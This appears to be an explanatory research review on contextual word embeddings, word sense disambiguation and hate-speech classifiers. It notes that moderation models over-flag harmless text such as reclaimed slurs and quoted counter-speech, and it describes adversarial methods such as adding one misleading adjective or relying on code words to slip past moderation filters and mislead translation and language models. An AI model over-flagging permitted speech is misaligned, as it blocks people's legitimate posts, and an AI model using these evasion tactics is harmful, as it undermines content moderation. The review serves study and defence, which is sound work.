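A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for one occurrence of a word from the text around it. "Sick" gets one vector in "sick beat" and another in "sick child", and nobody has to list the word's senses or choose among them beforehand. ELMo, an early model of this kind, uses recurrent networks that read the text in both directions. BERT and the GPT models use transformers, whose central operation is self-attention.

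### How self-attention gives each occurrence its own vector

A transformer starts from a static table of vectors. BERT looks up a vector for each word or word fragment, so "sick" still starts with one vector that blends its meanings. The model then adds information about each vector's position in the text and revises all the vectors once in each of its layers, of which the smaller version of BERT has 12.

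In each layer, learned matrices turn the current vector $x_i$ of every word into three new ones: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$. The query of one word and the key of another determine how strongly the second affects the first. For word $i$, the weight on word $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weights for word $i$ are positive and add up to 1. The layer uses them to average the values, and adds the result to the word's old vector:

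$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, u_j$$

In a simplified example, each word vector has two numbers, one for illness and one for praise, and "sick" starts at (0.9, 0.1). A classifier with weights of −2 and 2 gives it a score of −1.6, as in the earlier concert review. In "sick beat", the attention weight from "sick" to "beat" is 0.8. The value vector of "beat" is (−1, 1) and that of "sick" is zero, so attention adds (−0.8, 0.8) to the vector for "sick". The new vector is (0.1, 0.9), which scores 1.6. In "sick child", "child" has the same weight and a value vector of (0.1, −0.1), so the new vector is (0.98, 0.02) and the score is −1.92.

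The separation depends on weights that differ between pairs of words. If every word put weight $1/n$ on each of the text's $n$ words, each vector would gain the same amount, and the average over the text would be the average of $x_j + u_j$. Each word would again have one fixed vector, and so one fixed score. With unequal weights, "beat" can change "sick" a lot and "child" hardly at all.

A real layer does this with several sets of matrices, then passes each vector through a small neural network. Because layers are stacked, a clue can also reach a word through other words. BERT learns its matrices by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next word, and each of its vectors depends only on the text up to that word, so "sick" at the start of a text has the same vector whether "beat" or "child" follows. The difference appears only in the second word's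 vector.

The averaging classifier had a fixed error because it gave a word the same score in every sentence. With contextual embeddings, the score depends on the text, so the error need not be constant. In the example, "sick beat" scores 0.4 below the ideal 2, compared with 3.6 below for the static vector. An operator can also, in principle, flag a threat that contains "shoot" and pass a wedding photographer's message that contains the same word, which no threshold on a fixed score allows. An attacker can no longer learn what a word will add to other texts by submitting it alone.

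All this is only what the design permits. Whether a trained model's vectors really separate senses is a matter of measurement.

### Do occurrences group by sense?

It is well established that contextual models give the same word different vectors in different contexts. Ethayarajh (2019) measured this in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* by taking words that appeared in at least five different sentences and averaging the cosine similarity between the vectors for each word's occurrences. He subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen words, because almost all vectors in these models point in roughly the same direction. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the vectors for a word's occurrences became less similar in higher layers.

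He also looked for the single direction that accounts for the most variation among a word's occurrences. On average it accounted for less than 5%, which he took as an upper limit on how well a static vector could replace the contextual ones. That interpretation is probably not quite right. If the vectors are of similar length, the best direction must account for at least as large a share as their average cosine similarity. In several layers of GPT-2, even random words had a similarity of about 0.6, so the share should have been at least about 60%, but the reported share, before any correction, was only around 30%. The calculation may have removed the average vector first, as is usual with this technique, in which case it measured how varied the differences between occurrences are. Either way, the result counts against the idea that these models pick from a few fixed sense vectors, because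 with five such vectors, one direction would have to account for at least a fifth of the variation.

A word's vectors can vary across contexts without separating by sense, though. The words whose vectors changed most included "the", "of" and "to", which have no senses comparable to those of "sick". Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts drives these changes more than the number of its meanings does.

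Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, tested directly whether contextual embeddings separate the senses of a word. They took sentences in which people had labelled the sense of an ambiguous word and stored the vector of each labelled occurrence. For a new occurrence, the program found the most similar stored vector of the same word and assigned its sense. This method involves almost no training, so it can succeed only if occurrences with the same sense already have similar vectors.

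| F1 (%) | SensEval-2 | SensEval-3 | SemEval-2007, broad senses | SemEval-2007, fine senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent sense | 54.8 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 52.6 |
| BERT | 76.1 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 59.8 |
| Best other system | 66.9 | 73.4 | 90.6 | 71.4 |

On all four tests, choosing a word's sense with BERT's vectors worked better than always choosing its most frequent sense. In a two-dimensional plot of "bank" with six senses, BERT's vectors form clear clusters for some senses, ELMo's form slight clusters, and those from a third model, Flair, form hardly any.

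The method did much worse than other systems on the two SemEval tests, which cover the senses of many different words and have no training sentences of their own. The training text for SensEval-3 had about 33 examples for each sense of a word, while the two collections used for SemEval had five to seven. With so few examples, the closest stored sentence may resemble the new one in topic or grammar rather than sense. The best system on these tests also used BERT vectors, but trained a neural network on top of them. The vectors therefore contain much of the information about senses, but measuring the distance between them is not enough to extract it.

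At least one of the published errors looks like a labelling mistake. The program matched two sentences that use "land bank" to mean a company's stock of land, but the match was counted as an error because one of the sentences was labelled as referring to a financial institution.

### Accuracy on rare senses in 2026

A system can score well on tests of this kind by getting common senses right, but an attacker picks rare ones. FEWS, a dataset built around less common words and senses, is closer to what an attacker would use. Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026), in *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, used it to train small language models for word sense disambiguation. Given a sentence and the possible senses of one word, the models learned to reason from the neighbouring words before choosing a sense.

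Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with four billion parameters each, scored 0.61 and 0.54 on a sample of FEWS without this training, and 0.74 and 0.75 with it. On the full test, Qwen scored 76.5% on senses with a few training examples and 72.7% on senses with none. Always choosing the most frequent sense scored 51.5% on the senses with a few examples. GlossGPT, a 2025 system with the same first author, scored highest, at 90.7% and 79.5%.

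The hardest test set was hardEN, which contains 476 cases that earlier leading systems had failed. Qwen got 54.2% of them right, according to the results table. The paper's text gives 78.5%, but the table lists that figure for a different set of rare and specialised senses. Six of the older systems scored zero on hardEN because of how the cases were chosen.

Sumanathilaka and colleagues chose small models for their low cost, so their figures probably understate what the largest models of 2026 can do. But the figures are too favourable for code words, because the list of senses given to the model included even those with no training examples.

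### How much ambiguity matters to a classifier

WSD accuracy doesn't measure how many wrong labels contextual vectors prevent. The closest measurement is in *Contextual Embeddings* (2020), by Arora (not the Arora behind the theory of blended vectors), May and colleagues. They compared BERT's vectors with GloVe's and with random ones, which contain no information about meaning. They froze all three kinds, so the classifiers could learn from the labelled texts but not adjust the vectors. For sentiment and similar tasks they used Kim's convolutional network, and for labelling names they used a recurrent network that reads in both directions. Both networks use neighbouring words, so even the classifiers given static vectors had some context.

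To measure ambiguity in the naming task, they counted how many labels a word had in the training data. "Washington" appears there as a person, a place and an organisation. For sentiment, they computed for each word $w$ the share $p(w)$ of training sentences containing it that were positive. They averaged these shares over a sentence $S$ and took the entropy of the result:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{w \in S} p(w)\Big), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

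Entropy is 0 when the average is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when the average is one half. Arora, May and colleagues then split each validation set at the median and compared BERT's lead on the more ambiguous half with its lead on the other half. The last two columns of the table give the difference between those leads.

| Task | BERT's score (%) | Lead over GloVe | Lead over random | Extra lead on ambiguous half, GloVe | Extra lead on ambiguous half, random |
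|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (CoNLL-2003) | 94.8 | 2.7 | 9.1 | +5.9 | +7.7 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 91.6 | 6.4 | 11.2 | +6.0 | +8.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 85.9 | 6.9 | 13.4 | +6.5 | +3.3 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 88.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | −2.4 | +3.0 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 97.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 | +4.4 | +6.7 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 95.8 | 6.0 | 10.3 | +8.1 | +5.9 |
| Opinions (MPQA) | 89.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 | +2.9 | +7.1 |

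On SST, BERT led the random vectors by about 15 points on the more ambiguous half of the examples and by about 6 on the other half. Its lead over random vectors was larger on the more ambiguous half in all seven tasks, and its lead over GloVe was larger in six. The examples were also split by sentence complexity, measured by the length of names or by the distance between grammatically linked words. Across both ambiguity and complexity, BERT's lead over GloVe was larger for the half above the median in 11 of 14 comparisons.

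This supports the view that context helps with ambiguous words, but the sentiment measure also picks up sentences that mix praise and criticism. A sentence with three words whose positive shares are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.63 and an entropy of 0.95, although each word may have only one meaning. BERT may have an advantage on such sentences because it handles phrases like "creative but lacks focus" better. The measure can also miss the words most useful to an attacker. If "sick" is positive in a tenth of its training sentences, a text made up of such words has an entropy of 0.47, the same as a text made up of words that are positive nine times out of ten. A rave review full of "sick" could therefore end up in the unambiguous half.

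The result for names is better evidence, since Washington the person and Washington the city are different things with the same spelling. But the more ambiguous half may be harder for other reasons.

A further test in the same study suggests that contextual embeddings help more with sentence structure than with word meaning. On a diagnostic set of sentence pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.33 and GloVe 0.20 on questions about how the parts of a sentence fit together, and 0.19 and 0.13 on questions about word meaning. The word-meaning questions cover more than ambiguity, so the result is only a hint about ambiguous words.

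Static vectors also came closer to contextual ones as the training data grew. On MPQA they nearly matched BERT. On MR, however, a classifier with BERT vectors and a sixteenth of the labelled data still beat one with GloVe vectors and all the data. Arora, May and colleagues report that on production tasks at a large technology company, static and even random vectors did as well as contextual ones or slightly better. That evidence is anecdotal because the tasks are proprietary.

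### Harmless homonyms and reclaimed slurs

Hate-speech detection offers a more direct test, because some slurs have harmless homonyms. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for 29 abilities. One group of 30 cases uses words spelled like slurs in a harmless sense, as in "I had this queer feeling we were being watched". Another group of 81 contains reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves without hostility.

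"HateCheck" tested two BERT classifiers, each fine-tuned on a different set of labelled tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, whose workings are less well known.

| Accuracy (%) | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful use of a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless homonym | 66.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 33.3 |
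| Reclaimed slur | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

The two BERT classifiers distinguished hateful slurs from harmless homonyms to some extent. The first flagged 60% of the slurs and 33% of the homonyms, and the second flagged 41% and 30%. A classifier with one fixed score per word would flag both at the same rate if the other words were neutral. The comparison between slurs and homonyms is rough, because not every slur has a homonym and there were only 30 homonym cases. Röttger and colleagues didn't test a static classifier, so the gain from context is unknown.

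Reclaimed slurs were much harder to classify. The second BERT classifier flagged 67% of them, a higher share than it flagged of the hateful uses. Separating word senses may help little here, because a reclaimed slur often refers to the same group as the hostile one. The difference is in who is speaking and how, which may not be clear from a single sentence.

The results for individual words depend heavily on the labelled tweets used for training. The two BERT classifiers have the same architecture but different training data. The first correctly passed 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the N-word but none of 15 reclaimed uses of "queer". The second passed none of the N-word uses and 11 of the "queer" uses.

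Later models do much better on HateCheck overall. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested three open language models without any task-specific training. The best, Llama-3, reached an average F1 of 84.8%, but it tended to flag harmless text, including 93.75% of one type of reply that condemns hate speech by quoting it. It also did best when the prompt contained no definition of hate speech, and Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck was in its training data. The test cases have been public for years, so any newer model may also have been trained on them.

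In September 2026, Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*) ran four current language models on the test: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. Homonyms and reclaimed slurs still made up much of the harmless text about gay people that the models flagged. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people were reclaimed slurs. If these came from the 19 cases with the N-word, GLM passed 11 of them, whereas Perspective had passed none in 2020.

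A model can recognise a reclaimed slur and still moderate it wrongly. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares how well language models identify reclaimed uses with how they moderate them. Systems that identified these uses reasonably well on average still tended to treat them as hateful or toxic. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed example of all three slurs in the study. Part of the problem here is the rule that connects a meaning to a label, which better word vectors wouldn't change.

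### What context does not fix

A static classifier has to give a word the same score in every sense, and contextual embeddings remove that limit. The contextual model has to run when the text is classified, so distilled fastText filters and Model2Vec tables don't benefit. Ethayarajh built static vectors by taking the first principal component of each word's BERT vectors. Those from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on most standard word tests, but each word still had only one vector for all its senses.

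Static embeddings can confuse the meanings of a word, and the reason to accept this is their speed. Storage is not a reason, since Arora, May and colleagues put BERT at 440 megabytes and a GloVe table of 400,000 words at 480 megabytes.

Skewed training data affects contextual models too. If "sick" nearly always means ill in the text a model learned from, the model has few examples of the slang sense and may need a stronger clue before the word's vector shifts. The labelled data adds its own bias, as the two BERT classifiers showed. Wang and Song found a related problem by changing only the group named in a sentence. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. It often described the missed statements as personal dislike, as with "I really can't stand women like you". Giving the model a definition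 that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Senses absent from the training data are still difficult, but less so than with static vectors, because any clues in the surrounding words can now shift the vector. Language models did far better than word2vec on the coded posts of 2025 and 2026, but GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with ordinary words that had gained a new meaning. Commercial services have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that all of them let through too much implicit hate speech, which relies on coded messages, and were too strict with reclaimed slurs.

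TextFooler's success against BERT shows that contextual classifiers are still sensitive to word swaps in general. The effect of "online" on business articles shows that a swap can mislead a classifier without relying on a word's second meaning.

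## Misleading models that do read context

A contextual model uses the words around "sick" to work out its meaning, so an attacker can mislead it by changing those words. In the simplified example of self-attention, "beat" raised the score of "sick" from −1.6 to 1.6. "Beat" had an attention weight of 0.8 and "sick" had 0.2, so the exponential term for "beat" was four times as large. A reviewer might instead praise "a sick, feverish beat". If "feverish" has the same exponential term as "beat", those two words get weights of 4/9 each and "sick" gets 1/9, because the weights must add up to 1. If "feverish" also has the value vector that "child" had, (0.1, −0.1), attention adds (−0.4, 0.4) to the vector for "sick" instead of (−0.8, 0.8). The new vector is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0, so the classifier no longer counts "sick" as praise, although readers still do.

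In an averaging classifier, "feverish" would have added its own fixed score to the sum and left the score of "sick" alone.

Researchers have measured this weakness mainly in machine translation and word sense disambiguation (WSD), where a wrong sense is easy to detect. They counted how often a model picks the wrong sense, so their results don't show how often a text classifier assigns the wrong label.

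### How strongly a neighbour pulls towards a sense

The German for "spring" is *Frühling* when it means the season and *Quelle* when it means a source of water. In *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks*, Emelin, Titov and Sennrich (2020) gave Google Translate the sentence "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988", and it translated "spring" as *Quelle*. Without "hot", it used *Frühling*. They suspected that "hot" appears with the water sense so often in the training text that it outweighed "of 1988".

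To test this, they collected English nouns whose unrelated meanings German translates with different nouns. They then used the German translations in the training corpus to tell which sense each noun had in each English sentence. Any word that occurs in a sentence with "spring" in its water sense is an attractor for that sense, and its pull is the number of such sentences it occurs in. In film subtitles, the most frequent attractors for the season included "summer" and "winter", and those for the water source included "hot" and "water".

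The bias of a whole sentence $S$ towards a sense $s$ is the average pull of its words:

$$B(S, s) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{w \in S} c(w, s)$$

where $c(w,s)$ is the number of training sentences that contain both the word $w$ and the noun in sense $s$. Emelin and colleagues took the bias towards the strongest wrong sense and subtracted the bias towards the right one. They also tried a measure that corrects for how common each word and sense is, but the plain counts predicted errors slightly better.

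Like an averaging classifier, the formula uses one fixed number per neighbouring word and ignores word order, but it predicted the errors of models that do use word order. Emelin and colleagues trained a transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional network to translate subtitles, and three more models to translate news. They then paired every sentence in which a model chose the wrong sense with every sentence in which it chose the right one. Their correlation measure is the share of pairs in which the mistranslated sentence had the higher bias, minus the share in which it had the lower one. It was between 0.69 and 0.73 for the six models. If ties were rare, the mistranslated sentence had the higher bias in about 85% of pairs. Sentence length had almost no correlation with errors, so longer context alone did not help.

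On the 3,000 sentences with the highest bias, the transformers chose the right sense 77% to 82% of the time, compared with up to 96% on randomly chosen sentences. Across all the models, the error rate was up to 6.1 times as high on the biased sentences.

Part of this pull comes from how often each sense is used. A common sense appears in more sentences, so it has higher co-occurrence counts with nearly every neighbouring word. Emelin and colleagues collected 3,000 sentences that used each noun's rarest sense, and 73% of them (subtitles) and 64% (news) were also in the high-bias set.

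### Adding one adjective

Emelin and colleagues used the measure to design an attack that changes a single word. They started from sentences whose context seemed to settle the noun's sense. To check this, they hid the noun's translation in each German reference and kept the sentence only if a German BERT ranked a word with the right sense first. They also discarded the 10% of sentences most strongly biased towards a wrong sense.

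The attack then adds an adjective associated with another sense of the noun, or replaces an existing adjective with one. To keep the sentence natural, it uses only adjectives that describe the noun in its original sense somewhere in the training corpus. "Huge" can therefore go in front of a baseball "bat", but "flying" normally can't. The attack also drops a sentence if it is more than 20% harder for GPT-2 to predict than the original. An attempt counts as a success only if the model translated the noun correctly before the change and chose a sense associated with the adjective afterwards.

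In one successful attack, the original sentence describes a driver who "opens the boot" of a car to take out some flowers. After the attack changed this to "the large boot", the transformer translated "boot" as footwear. Adding "nasty" made it translate the bugs in a set of songs as insects instead of errors, and adding "different" made it translate letters in the post as letters of the alphabet. In all three cases, the rest of the sentence still makes the original meaning clear.

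Emelin and colleagues selected the 10,000 most promising altered sentences for subtitles and another 10,000 for news. They used the adjectives with the strongest pull and only changes next to the ambiguous noun, which had worked best. Depending on the model and the type of text, 4.6% to 24.4% of these sentences succeeded, up to 4.25 times the rate for randomly selected alterations. The selection needed only the training corpus, not the model's parameters or probabilities. These rates count altered sentences, but most originals had several altered versions and an attacker who could query the model would need only one to work, so the share of original sentences open to attack may be higher.

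Some altered sentences may have misled the model because they were truly ambiguous. Two bilingual judges chose the wrong sense for 11.2% of a sample of altered sentences and 11.5% of a sample of unaltered sentences. Emelin and colleagues conclude that the alterations did not make the sentences more ambiguous. However, the unaltered sample came from test sets that included the high-bias sentences, so it was probably harder than ordinary text. The paper does not report how often the judges and the model made mistakes on the same sentences. In the worst case, where all the judges' mistakes fell on sentences that also misled the model, nearly half of the successes would be doubtful at the highest success rate, and possibly all of them at the lowest.

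The same altered sentence rarely misled two models. Emelin and colleagues measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of altered sentences that misled both by the number that misled at least one. For models of different types, the overlap was 10% to 18% on subtitles and 6% to 9% on news. For two transformers trained on the same corpus with the same settings but different random starts, it was 25% on subtitles and 12% on news. If equally many sentences misled each transformer, about 40% of those that misled one would also mislead the other on subtitles, and about 22% on news.

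The test of vector length by Chattopadhyay and colleagues lacked such a control. In translation, at least, a new random start alone made most successful attacks fail.

These translation models are small by current standards, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reports that the best commercial language models now match specialised WSD systems but still often get the less common senses of a word wrong. Biases of this kind also persist in machine translation.

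### Adjectives linked to the opposite sense

*Fool Me If You Can*, a dataset by Ballout and colleagues (2024), applies the same idea to WSD. A model has to choose between two senses of a word in four sets of sentences. The first set uses the word in a context that fits its meaning. The second adds an adjective that supports the intended sense, and the third replaces that adjective with one linked to the opposite sense. The fourth has newly written, natural sentences in which the context points away from the expected meaning. Invented examples for the four sets, in order, are a player swinging a "bat", a "wooden bat" and a "nocturnal bat", and a team leaving its bat in a cave.

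In their 2026 study of small language models, Sumanathilaka and colleagues retested Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, which they had trained to reason from neighbouring words, and compared their scores with earlier results on the dataset. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| F1 (%) | Ordinary | Supporting adjective | Opposing adjective | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 94.5 | 96.9 | 88.8 | 71.5 |
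| BERT-large | 97.0 | 97.8 | 87.4 | 68.9 |
| T5-XL | 99.1 | 99.2 | 90.7 | 71.0 |
| Mixtral | 98.7 | 99.3 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.6 | 99.0 | 79.0 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3, retrained | 96.6 | 96.9 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Qwen 3, retrained | 97.0 | 97.2 | 84.7 | 85.2 |

A single opposing adjective lowered every model's score, and larger models weren't more robust. Llama 3 fell from 98.6% to 79.0%, while RoBERTa-base, with about a sixtieth of the parameters, fell only from 94.5% to 88.8%. On the sentences with misleading contexts, all the older models scored between 66% and 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two senses.

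The retrained models did much better on misleading contexts, although they had never trained on this dataset. Sumanathilaka and colleagues attribute this to the models' reasoning. They also call the models' performance on the other three sets "comparable", which is generous, because opposing adjectives lowered Qwen's score by 12 points and Gemma's by 15. Both models scored below RoBERTa, BERT and T5 on the opposing-adjective set. Some of the older models had probably trained on the dataset's own examples, which would help to explain why they scored higher there.

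Sumanathilaka and colleagues' training method may also have contributed to the drop. For each training sentence, a program picked the five neighbouring words whose vectors were most similar to that of the ambiguous word, and the reasoning in the worked answers was based on those words. If an adjective such as "nocturnal" appeared near "bat", the program would probably pick it. The models may therefore have learned to give weight to the kind of word that the opposing set contains, though the retest doesn't show whether they did.

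These sentences were also the same for every model. Someone attacking a particular model could try many adjectives and keep the ones that worked, so the scores may understate the weakness. *MADAWSD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes defending against such cases by having several language-model agents debate the word's sense.

### Training an encoder to represent the word itself

Some contextual models are easy to mislead because they represent the sentence more than the word. *LANE* (de Sá, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied encoders that judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The encoder turns each sentence, with the word marked, into a vector, and the two vectors should be close if the word has the same sense in both. The paper found that marking a different word in the same sentence hardly changed the vector.

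Such an encoder can do well on ordinary sentence pairs by using the topic alone. If two sentences both mention loans and interest, "bank" probably means the same in both. The method would fail if a writer used a word in one sense while discussing a topic that suggests another, as in a review that praises a concert at a children's hospital as "sick".

LANE adds training pairs that a model can't classify by topic alone. For example, "Sound carries well over water" appears twice, with "carries" marked in one copy and a different word marked in the other, and training pushes the two vectors apart. If the original pair used the word in the same sense, LANE keeps both sentences but marks a random other word in the first and labels the pair as different. It adds these examples gradually because training got stuck on a poor solution when they were included from the first pass through the data.

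The gains were small when De Sá and colleagues tested three encoders on five datasets. The best encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, improved in accuracy from 70.5% to 72.1% on one dataset and from 75.2% to 77.3% on another, but stayed at 75.9% on a third. The largest gain for any encoder was 3.4 points, and in two cases accuracy fell slightly. In a test on 13 languages, average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.2%, though accuracy fell by 1 point in Italian and 2.4 points in Farsi.

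"Adversarial" here describes the training examples, and none of these tests involved an attack. The added pairs only require different words in one sentence to have different vectors, a requirement that a static embedding table would meet without any training on senses. They don't teach the encoder to choose the right sense when the context is misleading. LANE should therefore stop an encoder from ignoring the marked word, but it may do little about a neighbouring word that pulls it towards the wrong sense.

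### Where in the model the error arises

A contextual model can give a wrong answer either because its vectors reflect the wrong sense of a word or because they reflect the right sense but the last step fails to use it. Two studies are relevant to the second case, though neither tested an attack on a classifier.

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked four language models, each with about seven billion parameters, whether sentences were ambiguous. Their dataset has 1,529 sentences, which they made by changing words or word order in 40 originals. For sentences with ambiguous words, average accuracy over eight versions of the question ranged from 26.8% for Gemma to 49.1% for Qwen 2.5. More than half of these sentences were unambiguous, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten all four models. Most models tended to answer "yes", and Gemma did so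 almost every time.

The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal vectors of two of the models, Llama 3 and Gemma. Using the vector of the last noun or the final punctuation mark, the probes distinguished ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones with at least 90% accuracy from the fifth layer on. Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about ambiguity that they don't use well in their answers.

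That conclusion is weaker for word senses than it seems. The probes used only 142 versions of one sentence, "The man saw the woman with the telescope", which is grammatically ambiguous because either person could have the telescope. The ambiguous versions mostly replaced "telescope" with another viewing instrument, such as binoculars, while the unambiguous ones used unrelated nouns such as "book". A probe on the last noun could therefore succeed by recognising viewing instruments, and it could probably do that with static vectors too. Probes on the first noun or verb reached only 60% to 70%, and in these models the vectors for those words can't reflect the last noun because it comes later.

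In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra compared pairs of sentences that use one word in two senses, such as "bank" for money and for a river. They followed the word's vector through the layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (32 billion). At each layer, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the word's two vectors, and how much the next-word predictions from that layer differed between the two sentences.

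In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together. For unrelated senses in Qwen, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. The predictions, however, kept diverging to the end.

To check that the late-layer vectors still contained the difference, Scott and colleagues took the word's vector from one sentence and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the other sentence. In the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the vector came from. In the early layers, 23% to 41% matched.

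Scott and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the two senses apart but that cosine similarity in the late layers understates the difference. This would matter to a filter that compares a post's final vectors with those of known abuse. A trained classifier is less likely to be affected, because a linear rule can easily detect some differences that barely change the angle between vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet a classifier that uses only the second number can separate them. Scott and colleagues suggest measuring similarity with vectors from the middle layers, but did not test this in a working system.

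The experiment has weaknesses too. All three models read only from left to right, so "pen" must have the same vector in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", a pair that passed the researchers' checks. Other pairs differ in much more than the sense of the word. Scott and colleagues showed that the distances were larger than those caused by swapping the order of words in a sentence, but they didn't compare sentences that use a word in the same sense in equally different contexts. Some of the measured distance may therefore come from other differences between the sentences. The swaps in late layers were also almost certain to succeed, because a model predicts the next word from the final vector of the word before it.

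If the conclusion holds, a filter can miss the difference between two senses even when the model uses that difference. Misleading adjectives like those in the translation attack cause another kind of error, in which the model's own output has the wrong sense. Comparing middle-layer vectors wouldn't correct that.

### Choosing the word or shaping its surroundings

Choosing a word with several meanings can be enough to mislead a classifier that averages static word embeddings. In the earlier concert review, three uses of "sick" flipped the label, no matter how clearly the surrounding words referred to music.

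The same review would be a poor attack on a contextual model, because "band", "songs" and "crowd" can all shift the model's representation of "sick" towards praise. The attacker also has to change the context, either by adding words associated with illness or by removing words associated with music. Which changes work depends on the sentence and the model, as the low success and transfer rates of the translation attack suggest.

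It is harder to mislead a contextual model without also misleading readers, because both use the surrounding words. An attacker can give readers as many clues to the intended sense as they need without helping a static classifier, provided that the added words have neutral scores, but each clue may help a contextual model. The attacker has to find words that push the model towards the wrong sense without doing the same to readers, as "large" did with "boot".

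If the readers already know the intended sense, the attacker can leave out the clues. "That was sick" gives a contextual model little context, so it will probably favour the sense that was more common in its training text, while skateboarders will understand it as praise. A new code word in an otherwise neutral message can get past both static and contextual classifiers in the same way.

A classifier can misinterpret one word and still get the label right from the rest of the text, whereas a translation model has to choose one German word for "boot", so a wrong sense shows up immediately. A classifier can also get the label wrong when it has the right sense, because an added adjective has its own effect. "Nasty" would probably lower a review's sentiment score whether "bugs" meant insects or errors. An experiment on classifiers would therefore have to separate the adjective's own effect from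 its effect on how the model interprets the ambiguous word, for example by adding the same adjective to sentences in which an unambiguous synonym replaces that word.
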